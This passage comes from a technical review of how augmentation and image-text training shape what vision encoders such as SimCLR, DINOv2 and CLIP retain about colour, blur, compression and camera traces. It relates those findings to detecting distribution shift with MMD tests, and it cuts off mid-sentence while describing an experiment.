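Training on augmented images weakens information about colour, crop and blur in an encoder's embeddings but rarely erases it. Experiments between 2020 and 2023 found that contrastive encoders trained with all three augmentations lost much of their information about colour, but their embeddings still reflected crops and blur. The largest losses occurred in the projection head, which most monitoring pipelines discard. Fewer measurements exist for newer encoders such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, but those suggest that blur changes their embeddings only a little.

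### What the projection head removes

The theorem on content and style covers only the projection head's output $z$, not the embedding $h$ one layer earlier. Chen and colleagues compared the two when they introduced SimCLR in 2020. They trained small networks to identify, from either vector, which transformation had been applied to an image. For this experiment they augmented images with rotation, Gaussian noise and Sobel filtering (which turns an image into a map of its edges), as well as the usual crops and colour changes. Both vectors had 2,048 numbers, so a difference in length cannot explain the results.

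| What the network had to tell | Guessing | From $h$ | From $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Rotation by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or noisy | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or Sobel-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

A network predicting the rotation angle from the head's output, $z$, did no better than guessing, which is close to the exact invariance of the theorem. From the embedding before the head, the angle could still be predicted two times in three. For greyscale, only a fifth of the views are grey, so always guessing colour gives a 20% error, and a network reading $z$ cut that to 2.6%. The head's output was therefore far from invariant to greyscale, one of SimCLR's standard augmentations. The experiment did not cover crops or blur.

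Chen and colleagues conjectured that the earlier layer keeps more information because the head can remove colour or orientation afterwards, so the encoder can retain them where they help to recognise objects. Consistent with this, a linear classifier was more than 10 percentage points more accurate at recognising ImageNet objects from $h$ than from $z$.

*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) proves that the contrastive loss favours a fully invariant $z$ when no two images share an augmented version. Replacing the outputs for all versions of an image with their average never increases the loss. Any information about augmentations that remains in a real $z$, such as greyscale, therefore reflects the limits of the network and its training.

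A head can also make information faint without removing it. In *Unraveling Projection Heads in Contrastive Learning*, Gui, Ma and Zhong (2023) froze a trained ResNet-18 and fitted a linear head to it with SimCLR's loss. The directions that separated object classes were mostly those the head stretched or compressed the most. In their theory, the strength of the augmentations and the temperature $\tau$ determine whether the head stretches or compresses these directions. A linear head that compresses a direction without reducing it to zero loses no information in principle, but it can hide a shift from an MMD test, as in the 32-number example. Heads may treat contrast or sharpness the same way, but this is an inference, because Gui and colleagues studied directions that separate classes.

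### Thirty transformations, six encoders

In *Substance or Style*, Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test of what embeddings retain. They applied 30 transformations to every ImageNet photograph, including hue shifts, crops, blur, noise, text overlays and artistic styles. They computed embeddings with frozen encoders, then trained a small network to identify from the embedding alone which transformation, if any, each image had undergone. They chose transformations that a trained person should identify every time, so they attributed errors to information missing from the embedding.

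A second task was closer to monitoring. The probe had to sort images into nine categories of transformation plus "unaltered". It was trained on 28 transformations, and the test included 15 more. For example, it learned "style transfer" from six styles and then had to assign seven new ones to that category.

Three of the six encoders had the same architecture and were trained on the same 300 million images: SimCLR, a masked autoencoder (MAE), and CAN, which combines masking, a contrastive loss and noise prediction. The other three were CLIP, ALIGN (a similar image-text encoder) and a network trained on ImageNet's labels.

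| Encoder | 31 classes, all seen in training | 10 categories, some transformations unseen | Unseen noise only | Unseen styles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | 98.3% | 88.1% | 86.3% | 49.3% |
| MAE | 97.7% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 28.9% |
| ALIGN | 96.7% | 89.2% | 85.7% | 69.6% |
| CLIP | 96.5% | 91.0% | 76.6% | 86.2% |
| Supervised | 94.1% | 79.1% | 61.1% | 41.9% |
| SimCLR | 93.1% | 87.3% | 59.6% | 54.3% |

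The two encoders trained with masking did best on fine detail, and the two image-text encoders did best on unseen styles. The ranking changes so much between columns that no encoder is the most sensitive overall. MAE was the best at recognising new kinds of noise and the worst at recognising new styles. Its probe often labelled images in those styles as unaltered or only filtered.

SimCLR came last on the first task, but an invariant encoder would have scored far below its 93%. Its errors were concentrated in the colour changes. When hue was shifted by 64 steps, the probe labelled 45% of images as unaltered, and it also did poorly on brightness and saturation. SimCLR was comparable to the other models on the remaining transformations, including Gaussian blur, even though blur was one of its training augmentations. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that SimCLR's default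 recipe applies blur to fewer views than colour jitter.

With all six encoders, the probe often misclassified medium blur as light blur. A monitor might therefore detect blur but be slow to detect that it is getting worse.

Rashtchian and colleagues also repeated the comparison between SimCLR's two layers. Using a probe with a hidden layer of 128 units, accuracy on the 31 classes was 90.67% from the embedding and 75.79% from the head's output, a gap of 14.88 points. On the task with unseen transformations, the gap was 7.19 points. Compression may account for part of these gaps, because the head reduced 1,024 numbers to 128. Chen and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing vectors of equal length, and accuracy was still higher from the embedding.

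Some of the information that seemed lost after the head was still in its output, but a linear probe could not recover it. The linear probe identified 72% of the transformations, while a probe with about 16,000 hidden units identified 83%. An MMD test with a fixed kernel may not benefit from information stored in this form.

These accuracies are generous estimates of what a monitor could achieve, because the probes were trained on labelled examples of transformed images. But the results rule out the simplest worry, that augmentation-trained embeddings contain no information about the properties the augmentations varied. They also weaken the assumption that an encoder recognises objects in altered images because it ignores the alterations. When Rashtchian and colleagues trained one probe to predict both the object and the transformation, its accuracy on objects hardly changed (84.4% instead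 of 84.6% for CLIP).

### How far the embeddings move

The power of an MMD test depends partly on how far the embeddings move, which probes do not measure. Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, measured this directly. They trained three models with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method similar to SimCLR, using different augmentations. The "default" model had the standard set, the "spatial" model had only crops and flips, and the "appearance" model had only colour jitter, greyscale and blur. They then altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the embeddings before and after using cosine similarity, which is 1 when an embedding's direction is unchanged.

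| Encoder | Greyscale | Hue | Brightness | Flip | Crop | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Supervised | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| MoCo-v2, default | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| MoCo-v2, spatial | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| MoCo-v2, appearance | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.73 |

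The default encoder was close to invariant to greyscale, hue changes and mirroring. Crops and blur moved its embeddings a great deal, although it had trained on both. Blur moved its embeddings further than it moved an untrained network's. This was also true under Ericsson and Gouk's second measure, the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much embeddings ordinarily vary in each direction.

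The bound from the previous section turns these similarities into limits on the MMD. Suppose that every embedding has length 1 and that embeddings of unrelated images are roughly perpendicular. If the average similarity before and after a change is $c$, the mean squared movement is $2(1-c)$, and the median heuristic gives $\sigma^2\approx 2$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\le\frac{2(1-c)}{2}=1-c.$$

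The upper limit on the MMD is 0.04 for greyscale, 0.07 for hue and 0.71 for blur. By the earlier estimate, an MMD of 0.04 rules out reliable detection only for batches smaller than about 25 images, so even the greyscale limit does not by itself imply a blind spot. But the actual MMD could be much lower. If a hue shift moves different images' embeddings in different directions, the movements partly cancel, and an average similarity is not enough to tell whether this happens.

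Invariance also extended to changes not used in training. The appearance encoder never trained on sharpened or posterised images (posterising reduces the number of distinct tones), yet its similarity was 0.91 for both. An encoder may therefore ignore more kinds of change than its list of training augmentations includes.

To study real changes, Ericsson and Gouk used collections that show the same object or scene several times under different conditions. They compared every pair of images of each object.

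| Real change | Untrained | Default | Spatial | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object pose and scale | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Colour temperature of the light, on textures | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Camera exposure | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Camera blur | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Invariances learned from synthetic changes largely carried over. The spatial encoder was the most stable, or tied for most stable, under changes of viewpoint, and the appearance encoder was the most stable under changes of light colour, exposure and blur. The exposure result is the most relevant to monitoring, because a camera fault that alters exposure moves the default encoder's embeddings much less than an untrained network's.

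The similarity of 0.90 under blur does not show that training produced invariance, because the untrained network scored 0.91, which suggests that the blur in those photographs was mild. Contrary to the pattern, moving a spotlight around an object disturbed the spatial encoder least, even though that encoder had no colour or brightness augmentations. Ericsson and Gouk suggest that a moving spotlight in a dark room hides parts of the object, so the change may be partly spatial.

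The two kinds of invariance trade off against each other. When the task was to predict the properties of rendered scenes from the embeddings, the appearance encoder explained 22% of the variation in the spotlight's colour and the spatial encoder 91%. The appearance encoder did better on the object's rotation, explaining 79–84% of the variation against 62–67% for the spatial encoder. Concatenating the two embeddings nearly matched the better encoder on each property, with 90% for spotlight colour and 77–82% for rotation. A monitor could do the same with two frozen encoders, though the resulting vector would be longer.

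### Attempts to keep the lost information

Several groups changed the training itself, mainly because losing colour information hurts tasks such as identifying flowers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, first measured this effect in encoders trained with SimSiam, which predicts the embedding of one view of an image from that of another, without comparing different images. As they strengthened the colour jitter, the embeddings held less information about an image's colour histogram, and accuracy on flower species and food dishes fell. This happens because, with the best possible predictor, SimSiam's expected loss equals the variance of an image's embedding across its augmented versions, so lowering the loss means shrinking that variance.

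Their remedy, AugSelf, adds a second loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{SimSiam}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{AugSelf}}.$$

A small extra network takes the embeddings of both views and predicts how their augmentations differed. For crops it predicts the difference in position and size, and for colour the differences in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The encoder can lower this prediction loss only by keeping some information about those settings in $h$, while the projection head still learns to discard it.

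AugSelf raised accuracy on flower species from 59.2% to 72.2% with a ResNet-18 trained on a small set of photographs. Across two self-supervised methods and 11 datasets, it helped in 20 of 22 cases. The most direct evidence that it retains colour comes from a test in which Lee and colleagues shuffled the red, green and blue channels and trained a linear classifier to identify which of the six orders had been used. AugSelf raised accuracy on this test from 24.7%, not far above the 16.7% expected from guessing, to 60.5%.

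AugSelf does not predict blur by default because, when Lee and colleagues trained an encoder only to predict blur, its embeddings were no more useful for recognising objects than those of an untrained network. Omitting blur makes sense for recognition but not for a monitor, since a failing camera is likely to produce less sharp images.

An earlier method, leave-one-out contrastive learning (LooC), gives each augmentation its own projection head and adds one head that is invariant to all of them (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*). To train the colour head, for example, LooC makes an extra view with the same colour jitter as the original view but a different rotation. Training pulls the colour head's outputs for those two views together and pushes them away from its outputs for views of the same image with other colours. Since all the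 heads take the same embedding as input, that embedding has to contain both the information that changes with the augmentations and the information that doesn't.

Xiao and colleagues tested this with rotation. A linear classifier on MoCo's embeddings identified which of four rotations an image had in 61.1% of cases. This fell to 43.3% after they added rotation to MoCo's augmentations, so the embedding had lost rotation information too, not just the head. LooC was also trained on rotated images, but reached 65.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet objects was 81.0% for ordinary MoCo, 79.4% with rotation added and 80.2% for LooC. On a dataset of about 1,000 plant and animal species, LooC with colour and rotation heads raised accuracy from 36.2% to 44.0%.

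Lee and colleagues reported that SimSiam with AugSelf beat LooC on every benchmark used to test both, and needed no extra views. The absolute scores make the difference look larger than it is, because Lee and colleagues' MoCo baseline was already 10 points higher on one of the flower tests than the baseline in the LooC paper. Each method gained about 3 points over its own baseline on that test.

*Seasonal Contrast* (2021) applied the idea of separate subspaces to satellite images of the same places in different seasons. The encoder had to preserve both what changes over time and what stays fixed. This is relevant to monitoring because the variation was real, not generated by software. In principle, one could train an encoder the same way on scans of the same patients from two machines. Rusak and colleagues describe a later variant that applies the contrastive loss at several depths of the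 encoder and gives the network the augmentation settings before the projection head.

A third approach replaces invariance with equivariance, which requires the embedding to change in a predictable way when the image does. Dangovski, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Equivariant Contrastive Learning*, define it as

$$f(T_g(x))=T'_g(f(x)),$$

where $T_g$ transforms the image and $T'_g$ is a fixed transformation of the embedding. Invariance is the special case in which $T'_g$ does nothing. Their method keeps SimCLR's loss for most augmentations and adds a network that predicts which of four rotations an image has undergone. It reached 72.5% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe.

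Before settling on rotation, Dangovski and colleagues tested each transformation on CIFAR-10. They started from SimCLR with crops alone, then either added the transformation to the augmentations or trained the encoder to predict it. Recognition improved when the encoder learned to ignore greyscale conversion and mirroring. For rotation, colour inversion and four levels of Gaussian blur, it improved when the encoder learned to predict the transformation and got worse when the encoder learned to ignore it. The blur result seems to conflict with the one Lee and colleagues reported in AugSelf, but they had trained on blur prediction alone, whereas Dangovski and colleagues combined it with a contrastive loss.

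Predicting a transformation encourages equivariance but does not guarantee it, as Dangovski and colleagues acknowledge. *Self-supervised learning of Split Invariant Equivariant representations* (2023) raises the same objection to methods that predict augmentation settings, and divides the embedding into an invariant part and an equivariant part. *Equivariant Representation Learning for Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Learning via Image Reconstruction* (2024) adds image reconstruction to the training loss to encourage equivariance. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) also uses reconstruction, but does not require the transformation's settings.

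These methods improve tasks such as recognition and localisation, but they may not improve a shift test as much. AugSelf's extra network has three layers and can read a faint signal, so colour need not be a large part of the embedding. Equivariance does not guarantee that a test will detect a shift either. If $T'_g$ rotates a rotationally symmetric distribution of embeddings about its centre, the individual embeddings move but the distribution stays the same.

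### Agreement or reconstruction

A theoretical result helps to explain why encoders trained with masking retained more about colour than SimCLR. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared joint embedding, the training goal of SimCLR and DINO, with reconstruction, the goal of a masked autoencoder. They studied linear encoders, for which they could solve both problems exactly.

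Their solutions become simple when the data vary along separate directions and the augmentations add variation along the same ones. Let $v$ be the natural variance in a direction and $a$ the variance that the augmentations add. An encoder with room for $k$ directions keeps the $k$ with the highest scores:

$$s_{\text{joint}}=\frac{v}{v+a},\qquad s_{\text{recon}}=\frac{v}{\sqrt{v+a}}.$$

The joint-embedding score is the fraction of a direction's variance that does not come from augmentation, so it does not depend on the total variance. The reconstruction score rises with the total variance, because leaving out a high-variance direction makes the reconstructed image visibly wrong. A made-up example with three directions shows the consequence.

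| Direction | $v$ | $a$ | Joint embedding | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Image contrast, varied by the augmentations | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| Faint scanner pattern, untouched by them | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

When each encoder has room for only two directions, both keep the anatomy. Joint embedding also keeps the faint pattern and drops contrast, while reconstruction keeps contrast and drops the pattern. A monitor built on the joint-embedding encoder would therefore miss a scanner change that affected only contrast, and one built on the reconstruction encoder would miss a change that affected only the faint pattern.

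Van Assel and colleagues instead treat variation such as contrast as noise that a good encoder should remove. They prove that when this noise is strong, joint embedding needs less carefully matched augmentations than reconstruction does, and that the reverse holds when it is weak. In the example, any amount of jitter makes joint embedding rank contrast below anatomy, but reconstruction does so only once $a$ exceeds 12, three times the natural variance.

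Real encoders are nonlinear, and hiding patches differs from adding noise, so Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks. They measured how much ImageNet recognition accuracy fell between the mildest and most severe levels of three corruptions. With a masked autoencoder, it fell by 28% for pixelation, 27% for noise and 20% for zoom blur. With DINO, it fell by 12%, 13% and 7%. This fits the idea that masked autoencoders retain more information about a corruption, but a drop in recognition is weak evidence about what an embedding contains. Rashtchian and colleagues' probes test that more directly, and their results on colour agree with the theory.

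### Newer encoders and training on crops alone

The older experiments assumed strong colour augmentation. Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, trained DINOv2 with cropping as the only augmentation, without resizing the crops, and still obtained state-of-the-art results when the training set was large enough. An encoder trained this way should be less likely to discard colour, and Ericsson and Gouk's spatial encoder, which kept colour, supports that expectation. But the DINOv2 results measure performance, which doesn't establish which image changes affect the embeddings.

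*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation via a Self-Supervised Semantic Bridge* (2026) offers a proof that, for encoders trained with colour changes, DINO's loss is lowest when the network's outputs don't vary with colour, contrast or style. DINO compares two output distributions by their cross-entropy, which is smallest when they agree. By the same reasoning, the ideal network would also give the same output for every crop of an image, and the proof does not rule out collapse, where every image gets the same output. The proof therefore describes an ideal output and is only weak evidence about the embeddings of a trained encoder.

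Measurements on those embeddings are scattered through papers on other subjects. *Align & Invert* (2025) reports that when 100 ImageNet photographs were blurred or reduced in resolution, DINOv2's patch embeddings stayed close to those of the original images, even when the damage was obvious to the eye. MoCo-v2, by contrast, responded strongly to blur. The two studies differed in architecture, blur strength and whether they compared patches or whole images, so the training method may not explain the contrast.

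*PixIE* (2026), a paper on brightening dark photographs, compares clean images with low-light versions. DINOv3 changed least of the encoders tested at the deepest layer examined. The paper compares trends across layers within each encoder, because the same cosine similarity can mean different things in different embedding spaces. The same caution applies to ranking monitors by similarity scores.

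*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) describes a DINOv3-based detector of AI-generated images that withstood compression, downscaling, noise and blur better than its rivals. The paper calls invariances inherited from DINOv3's training a plausible explanation but does not isolate their effect. Since the detector can still tell real photographs from generated ones, stability under blur can coexist with sensitivity to other subtle properties.

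DINOv3 embeddings retain information about position. *AutoRASOR* (2026), a paper on automating an electron microscope, found in 45 micrographs that patches near the edge had similar embeddings, and that the effect was stronger in later layers. This is a nuisance for micrographs, because the same texture should have the same embedding wherever it appears.

The table below compares the evidence. "Kept" means that a probe could detect the change or that the embedding moved substantially, and a dash means that the studies above have no measurement.

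| Change | Contrastive (SimCLR, MoCo-v2) | DINOv2 and DINOv3 | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation | weakened; similarity 0.93–0.94, and many hue shifts pass as unaltered | — | kept, better than in SimCLR |
| Brightness | partly weakened; similarity 0.77 | DINOv3 changes little in low light | kept, better than in SimCLR |
| Greyscale | a probe reads it almost perfectly, but similarity is 0.96 | — | — |
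| Crop or position | kept; similarity 0.19 for crops | DINOv3 patches carry position | kept, but central crops are harder to read than in CAN |
| Gaussian blur | kept; similarity 0.29 | DINOv2 patches change little | kept, though probes confuse its strengths |
| Lower resolution | — | DINOv2 patches change little | — |
| Noise | kept before the head, mostly lost after it; 60% on unseen kinds | — | kept; 95% on unseen kinds |
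| Rotation, when used as an augmentation | partly kept; 43–68% against 25% for guessing | — | — |
| Unseen artistic styles | partly kept; 54% | — | mostly missed; 29% |

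## What do image-text encoders such as CLIP ignore?

In a comparison of 47 encoders, image-text encoders such as CLIP generally retained more information about compression, sharpening and the camera than self-supervised ones did. Their training gives little reason to expect this, because captions rarely mention these properties. Experiments support two explanations: image-text training usually omits the strong colour and blur augmentations used in self-supervised training, and the faint traces that cameras and software leave in a photograph help to predict what it shows.

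### Why captions might teach invariance

The argument resembles the theorem on content and style, with a caption in place of the second view. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume that an image is generated from semantic variables, such as an object's shape and colour, and image-specific variables, such as camera noise. A caption describes some of the semantic variables, omits others and may get a few wrong. Their idealised loss is the average distance between an image's embedding and its caption's, minus a term that grows as the embeddings spread out.

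They prove that the best image encoder under this loss depends only on the semantic variables that captions report correctly. The text encoder receives only the caption, so if the image encoder's output varied with a property the caption omits, the two outputs could not always agree. The best image encoder therefore ignores camera noise and any semantic property that captions leave out or randomly misreport.

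The proof allows semantic variables to depend on one another but assumes that camera noise is independent of them. It also requires the encoder to have exactly as many outputs as there are correctly reported variables. CLIP's actual loss may have a different minimum.

Small experiments support the theorem. Cai and colleagues trained encoders on photographs of simple objects with captions that mentioned only colour. Classifiers could recover the colour from the embeddings but almost nothing about the omitted properties, even when the embedding had up to four dimensions for this one property. Spare dimensions did encode style in von Kügelgen and colleagues' simulations with two views of an image, but a caption gives the image encoder nothing to match that information against. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023) reports a similar result for rendered scenes, where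 the image encoder discarded most information about object rotation, spotlight position and background colour. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (2023) also finds that features missing from captions contribute less to what the model learns.

Real captions do omit most technical properties. Cai and colleagues counted mentions of 146 concepts in LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned web images. The average object on their list appeared in 1.63% of captions, the average colour in 2.16%, and the average post-processing effect, such as "sepia" or "over-sharpened", in 0.0118%, or about one caption in 8,500. These rates don't measure how often captions omit an effect that is present, because sepia photographs are also much rarer than photographs of chairs. Still, the theory suggests that CLIP should be nearly insensitive to compression,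 sharpening and the choice of camera.

### Failing to name a change

Anis, Ali and Sarfraz (2025) seem to confirm this in *On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms*. They rotated photographs, blurred them, changed their brightness and made other alterations, then compared each image's embedding with the text embeddings of 27 descriptions of alterations. The correct description was the closest match for 3.5–3.6% of images with CLIP and 2.8–3.2% with SigLIP, compared with 3.7% for guessing. When they compared a caption describing the alteration with both versions of the photograph, the altered version was the closer match in only 41–47% of cases.

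These tests measure whether an image embedding matches particular words, not whether it contains the information. In the probing experiments described earlier, Rashtchian and colleagues could usually identify the alteration from CLIP's image embeddings, even for unseen artistic styles. CLIP and ALIGN were relatively weak on motion blur, perhaps because text seldom mentions it. A shift test uses only the image embeddings, so it may detect a change that CLIP cannot match to a description.

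### Traces of processing

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. They tested 47 frozen encoders: 24 image-text encoders (versions of CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2), 11 networks trained on ImageNet labels, and 12 self-supervised encoders (DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo v3). Unlike most robustness studies, theirs focused on changes that people may not notice.

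The first experiment covered four kinds of processing.

| Property | Possible values | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | quality 75, 85 or 95, each with full or reduced colour resolution | 17% |
| Sharpening | none or one of two strengths | 33% |
| Resizing | original size, half or double the width and height | 33% |
| Interpolation | one of four methods for computing pixels when resizing | 25% |

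For each property, Ramos and colleagues gave every training image a random value and trained a linear probe to predict that value from the embedding. They repeated the experiment on ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

Some image-text encoders exceeded 80% accuracy on JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing in the ImageNet test. The best encoder on these three properties and on interpolation was an image-text encoder that used ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional architecture. Many supervised networks also did well, and most of those were ConvNeXts, so architecture seems to matter as well as training method. Self-supervised encoders generally did worst. Interpolation was the hardest property for every family, though the best encoders still scored well above chance.

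A JPEG quality of 85 instead of 95 is a small change, and no ordinary caption would mention it. The high accuracies therefore contradict the prediction that image-text encoders discard whatever captions omit.

### Traces of the camera

Software can recompress an existing photograph but cannot retake it with another camera, so Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs whose files recorded the equipment and settings. They trained probes to predict the camera's maker (9 classes) and model (88 classes), the exposure time (16 classes), the size of the lens opening (aperture, 17 classes), the sensitivity of the sensor (ISO speed, 16 classes), and the focal length (13 classes).

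Such a probe could succeed by recognising the subject, for example if people usually photograph birds with long lenses. To limit this, they masked the central 95% of each image, which left too little for the encoders to recognise ImageNet objects. They also ensured that no photographer's images appeared in both the training and test sets, so the probe could not rely on personal style.

The probes still scored well above chance. On the camera's maker, where guessing gives 11%, every image-text encoder exceeded 20% and some exceeded 30%. Some supervised networks stayed below 20%, and no self-supervised encoder exceeded 30%. The families differed less than they did for processing, and self-supervised encoders were the best on some settings.

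Any of these encoders may detect larger changes. On ImageNet-ES, a set of ImageNet pictures rephotographed under controlled settings, all three families predicted aperture, ISO speed and shutter speed well above chance. ISO speeds ranged from 200 to 12,800 in that dataset, compared with 50 to 3,200 in the Flickr photographs. However, the ImageNet-ES images were not masked, so accuracies on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

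### Which images lie close together

A probe can use a direction in which the embeddings hardly vary, but an MMD test depends on distances between embeddings, which such a direction barely affects. Two further experiments by Ramos and colleagues are therefore more relevant to monitoring.

In the first, they found each Flickr photograph's ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space and counted how many came from the same kind of camera, smartphone or other. The share was 70% for a large CLIP model, 59% for a SigLIP model, 58% for MoCo v3 and 54% for DINOv2. With equal numbers of both kinds, the share would be about 50% if the camera had no effect. Because these images were unmasked, the shares may partly reflect what people choose to photograph with their phones.

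The second experiment removed that problem. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone released in 2018 or later and once with a digital camera from 2014 or earlier. Given one photograph as a query, the encoder had to retrieve its partner. The wrong answers all came from the same kind of camera as the query in one version of the test, and from the same kind as the partner in the other.

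Every encoder did worse when the wrong answers came from the same kind of camera as the query, and the drop was largest for image-text encoders. One of them fell from near-perfect retrieval to below 85%. In each additional error, a different scene taken with a similar camera was closer to the query than the same scene taken with a different camera. Changing the camera therefore moved the embedding further than changing the scene did for these images, which is a large movement for an MMD test.

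Processing can also interfere with recognition. Ramos and colleagues classified each test image by the labels of its nearest neighbours in a reference set. They first processed the reference images of the correct class in the same way as the test image and the rest differently, then did the reverse. With some encoders, accuracy differed greatly between the two setups. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation hardly mattered. Image-text encoders were again the most sensitive and self-supervised encoders the least.

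When all the reference images were processed one way and the test image another, accuracy usually fell only slightly. This setup is closer to what happens when a hospital changes its compression setting for all new images. A monitor might detect such a change even though it barely affects a nearest-neighbour classifier.

### Adding augmentations to image-text training

Fini, Astolfi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improved baselines for vision-language pre-training* that standard CLIP training uses only one image augmentation, a random crop that keeps most of the picture. DINOv2 and MoCo v3 train with much stronger augmentations. Ramos and colleagues suspected that this explained the difference between these encoder families, and tested it by changing only the augmentations.

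They trained a CLIP-style vision transformer on YFCC15M, a set of about 15 million captioned photographs, with and without DINOv2-style colour jitter, random greyscale and blur. They did this once from scratch and once starting from an encoder already trained on a larger collection. In both cases, the augmentations made probes for processing much less accurate, and processing interfered much less with recognition. Probes for camera settings also tended to become less accurate, but the drop was smaller and less consistent.

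This is good evidence that augmentation can remove traces of processing from an image-text encoder, though it comes from a single architecture. The weaker effect on camera settings is plausible because jitter, greyscale and blur are more like software edits than a change of lens or sensor.

SigLIP does not fit the explanation. Ramos and colleagues note that it encodes less about properties such as JPEG compression than other image-text encoders, even though its training includes no heavy augmentation. They do not identify the cause, and SigLIP differs from CLIP in both its loss and its training data, a private collection called WebLI. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) also trained a comparison model on WebLI with CLIP's loss. Probing that model for JPEG compression could help show whether the loss or the training data is responsible.

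SigLIP 2 is a less clear exception because its training includes augmented views. For the last 20% of training, *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) adds a loss that makes the embedding of a partial view match the embedding of the full image. It still computes the image-text loss on the original image so that augmentation does not weaken the link between images and captions.

Other developers have added augmentations because they improve recognition. Fini and colleagues combined colour changes, greyscale, blur and stronger cropping with changes to the text and the network, and raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by up to 11 percentage points without training on ImageNet's labels. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an image-text encoder at Meta with heavy cropping, mirroring, and brightness and saturation jitter, which raised average accuracy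 on six recognition tests by 0.7 points, and accuracy on a test of objects in unusual settings by 2.4 points. Neither group measured what information the embeddings lost. An image-text encoder trained with these augmentations may retain less information about how an image was processed than the original CLIP does, so knowing that a model is an image-text encoder isn't enough to tell what it ignores.

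### Metadata as shortcuts

A lack of augmentation explains why an encoder might keep a trace, but not why it would let the trace influence distances so much. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) propose in *Invisible Shortcuts* that metadata, the record of how someone took and processed a photograph, correlate with its subject. The traces then become a shortcut, an easily detected clue to the label or caption.

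In Re-LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images, camera settings correlate with the subjects of the captions. Photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. Exposure times differ between photographs of birds and those of kitchens, and apertures differ between photographs of weddings and those of eyewear.

A made-up example shows why this helps a network. Suppose the visible content of a small, unclear photograph makes football four times as likely as a plot of land. If traces of a long lens are three times as common in photographs of football as in photographs of land, and the two clues are otherwise independent, the odds of football rise from 4:1 to 12:1, or from 80% to 92%. Using the trace therefore lowers the loss.

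The theorem of Cai and colleagues doesn't capture this effect because it applies to an ideal encoder that identifies the reported content perfectly. Information about the lens would not improve such an encoder, even if lens and content were correlated. Real encoders often can't identify the content with certainty, so an indirect clue can improve their predictions even if no caption mentions it.

The same could happen in medicine. If portable X-ray machines are used mostly for the sickest patients, an encoder trained on X-rays and radiology reports could use traces of the machine to predict findings. Stojnić and colleagues did not test this, because they studied only general photographs.

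### Testing the shortcut explanation

Stojnić and colleagues measured the strength of these correlations with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for unrelated categories to 1 for a perfect association. The value for JPEG settings and object classes was 0.047 in the standard ImageNet collection and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k consistently encoded more metadata and were more easily distracted by it. This comparison is only suggestive, because the collections also differ in size and the training recipes were not identical.

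A controlled experiment by Stojnić and colleagues provides better evidence. They randomly assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings, then recompressed a chosen share of the class's images with that setting and the rest with random settings. At a share of 0%, the setting was unrelated to the class, and at 100%, every image in a class had the same setting. They trained a separate ResNet-50 on each version of the dataset.

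As the share rose, probes became better at predicting the JPEG setting from the embedding. They also became better at predicting resizing, camera maker and aperture, which the experiment had not tied to the classes. The networks had apparently become more sensitive to fine pixel patterns in general.

Strong correlations between class and JPEG setting reduced accuracy on the original test images but raised it on test images recompressed with the same correlation, as expected if the models used JPEG settings as a shortcut. Stojnić and colleagues found similar results with two vision transformers, and when they varied image size instead of JPEG compression.

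When the share was 0%, probes for the JPEG setting did little better than chance, and worse than probes on a network trained on the original ImageNet. Varying a property independently of the labels was enough to make the network largely ignore it, even though this training never required two versions of an image to have the same embedding.

For camera settings, Stojnić and colleagues used the roughly 40 million Re-LAION-2B images with recorded metadata. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and grouped images by maker, aperture, exposure and ISO speed. From these they built three training sets of 6.4 million images each:

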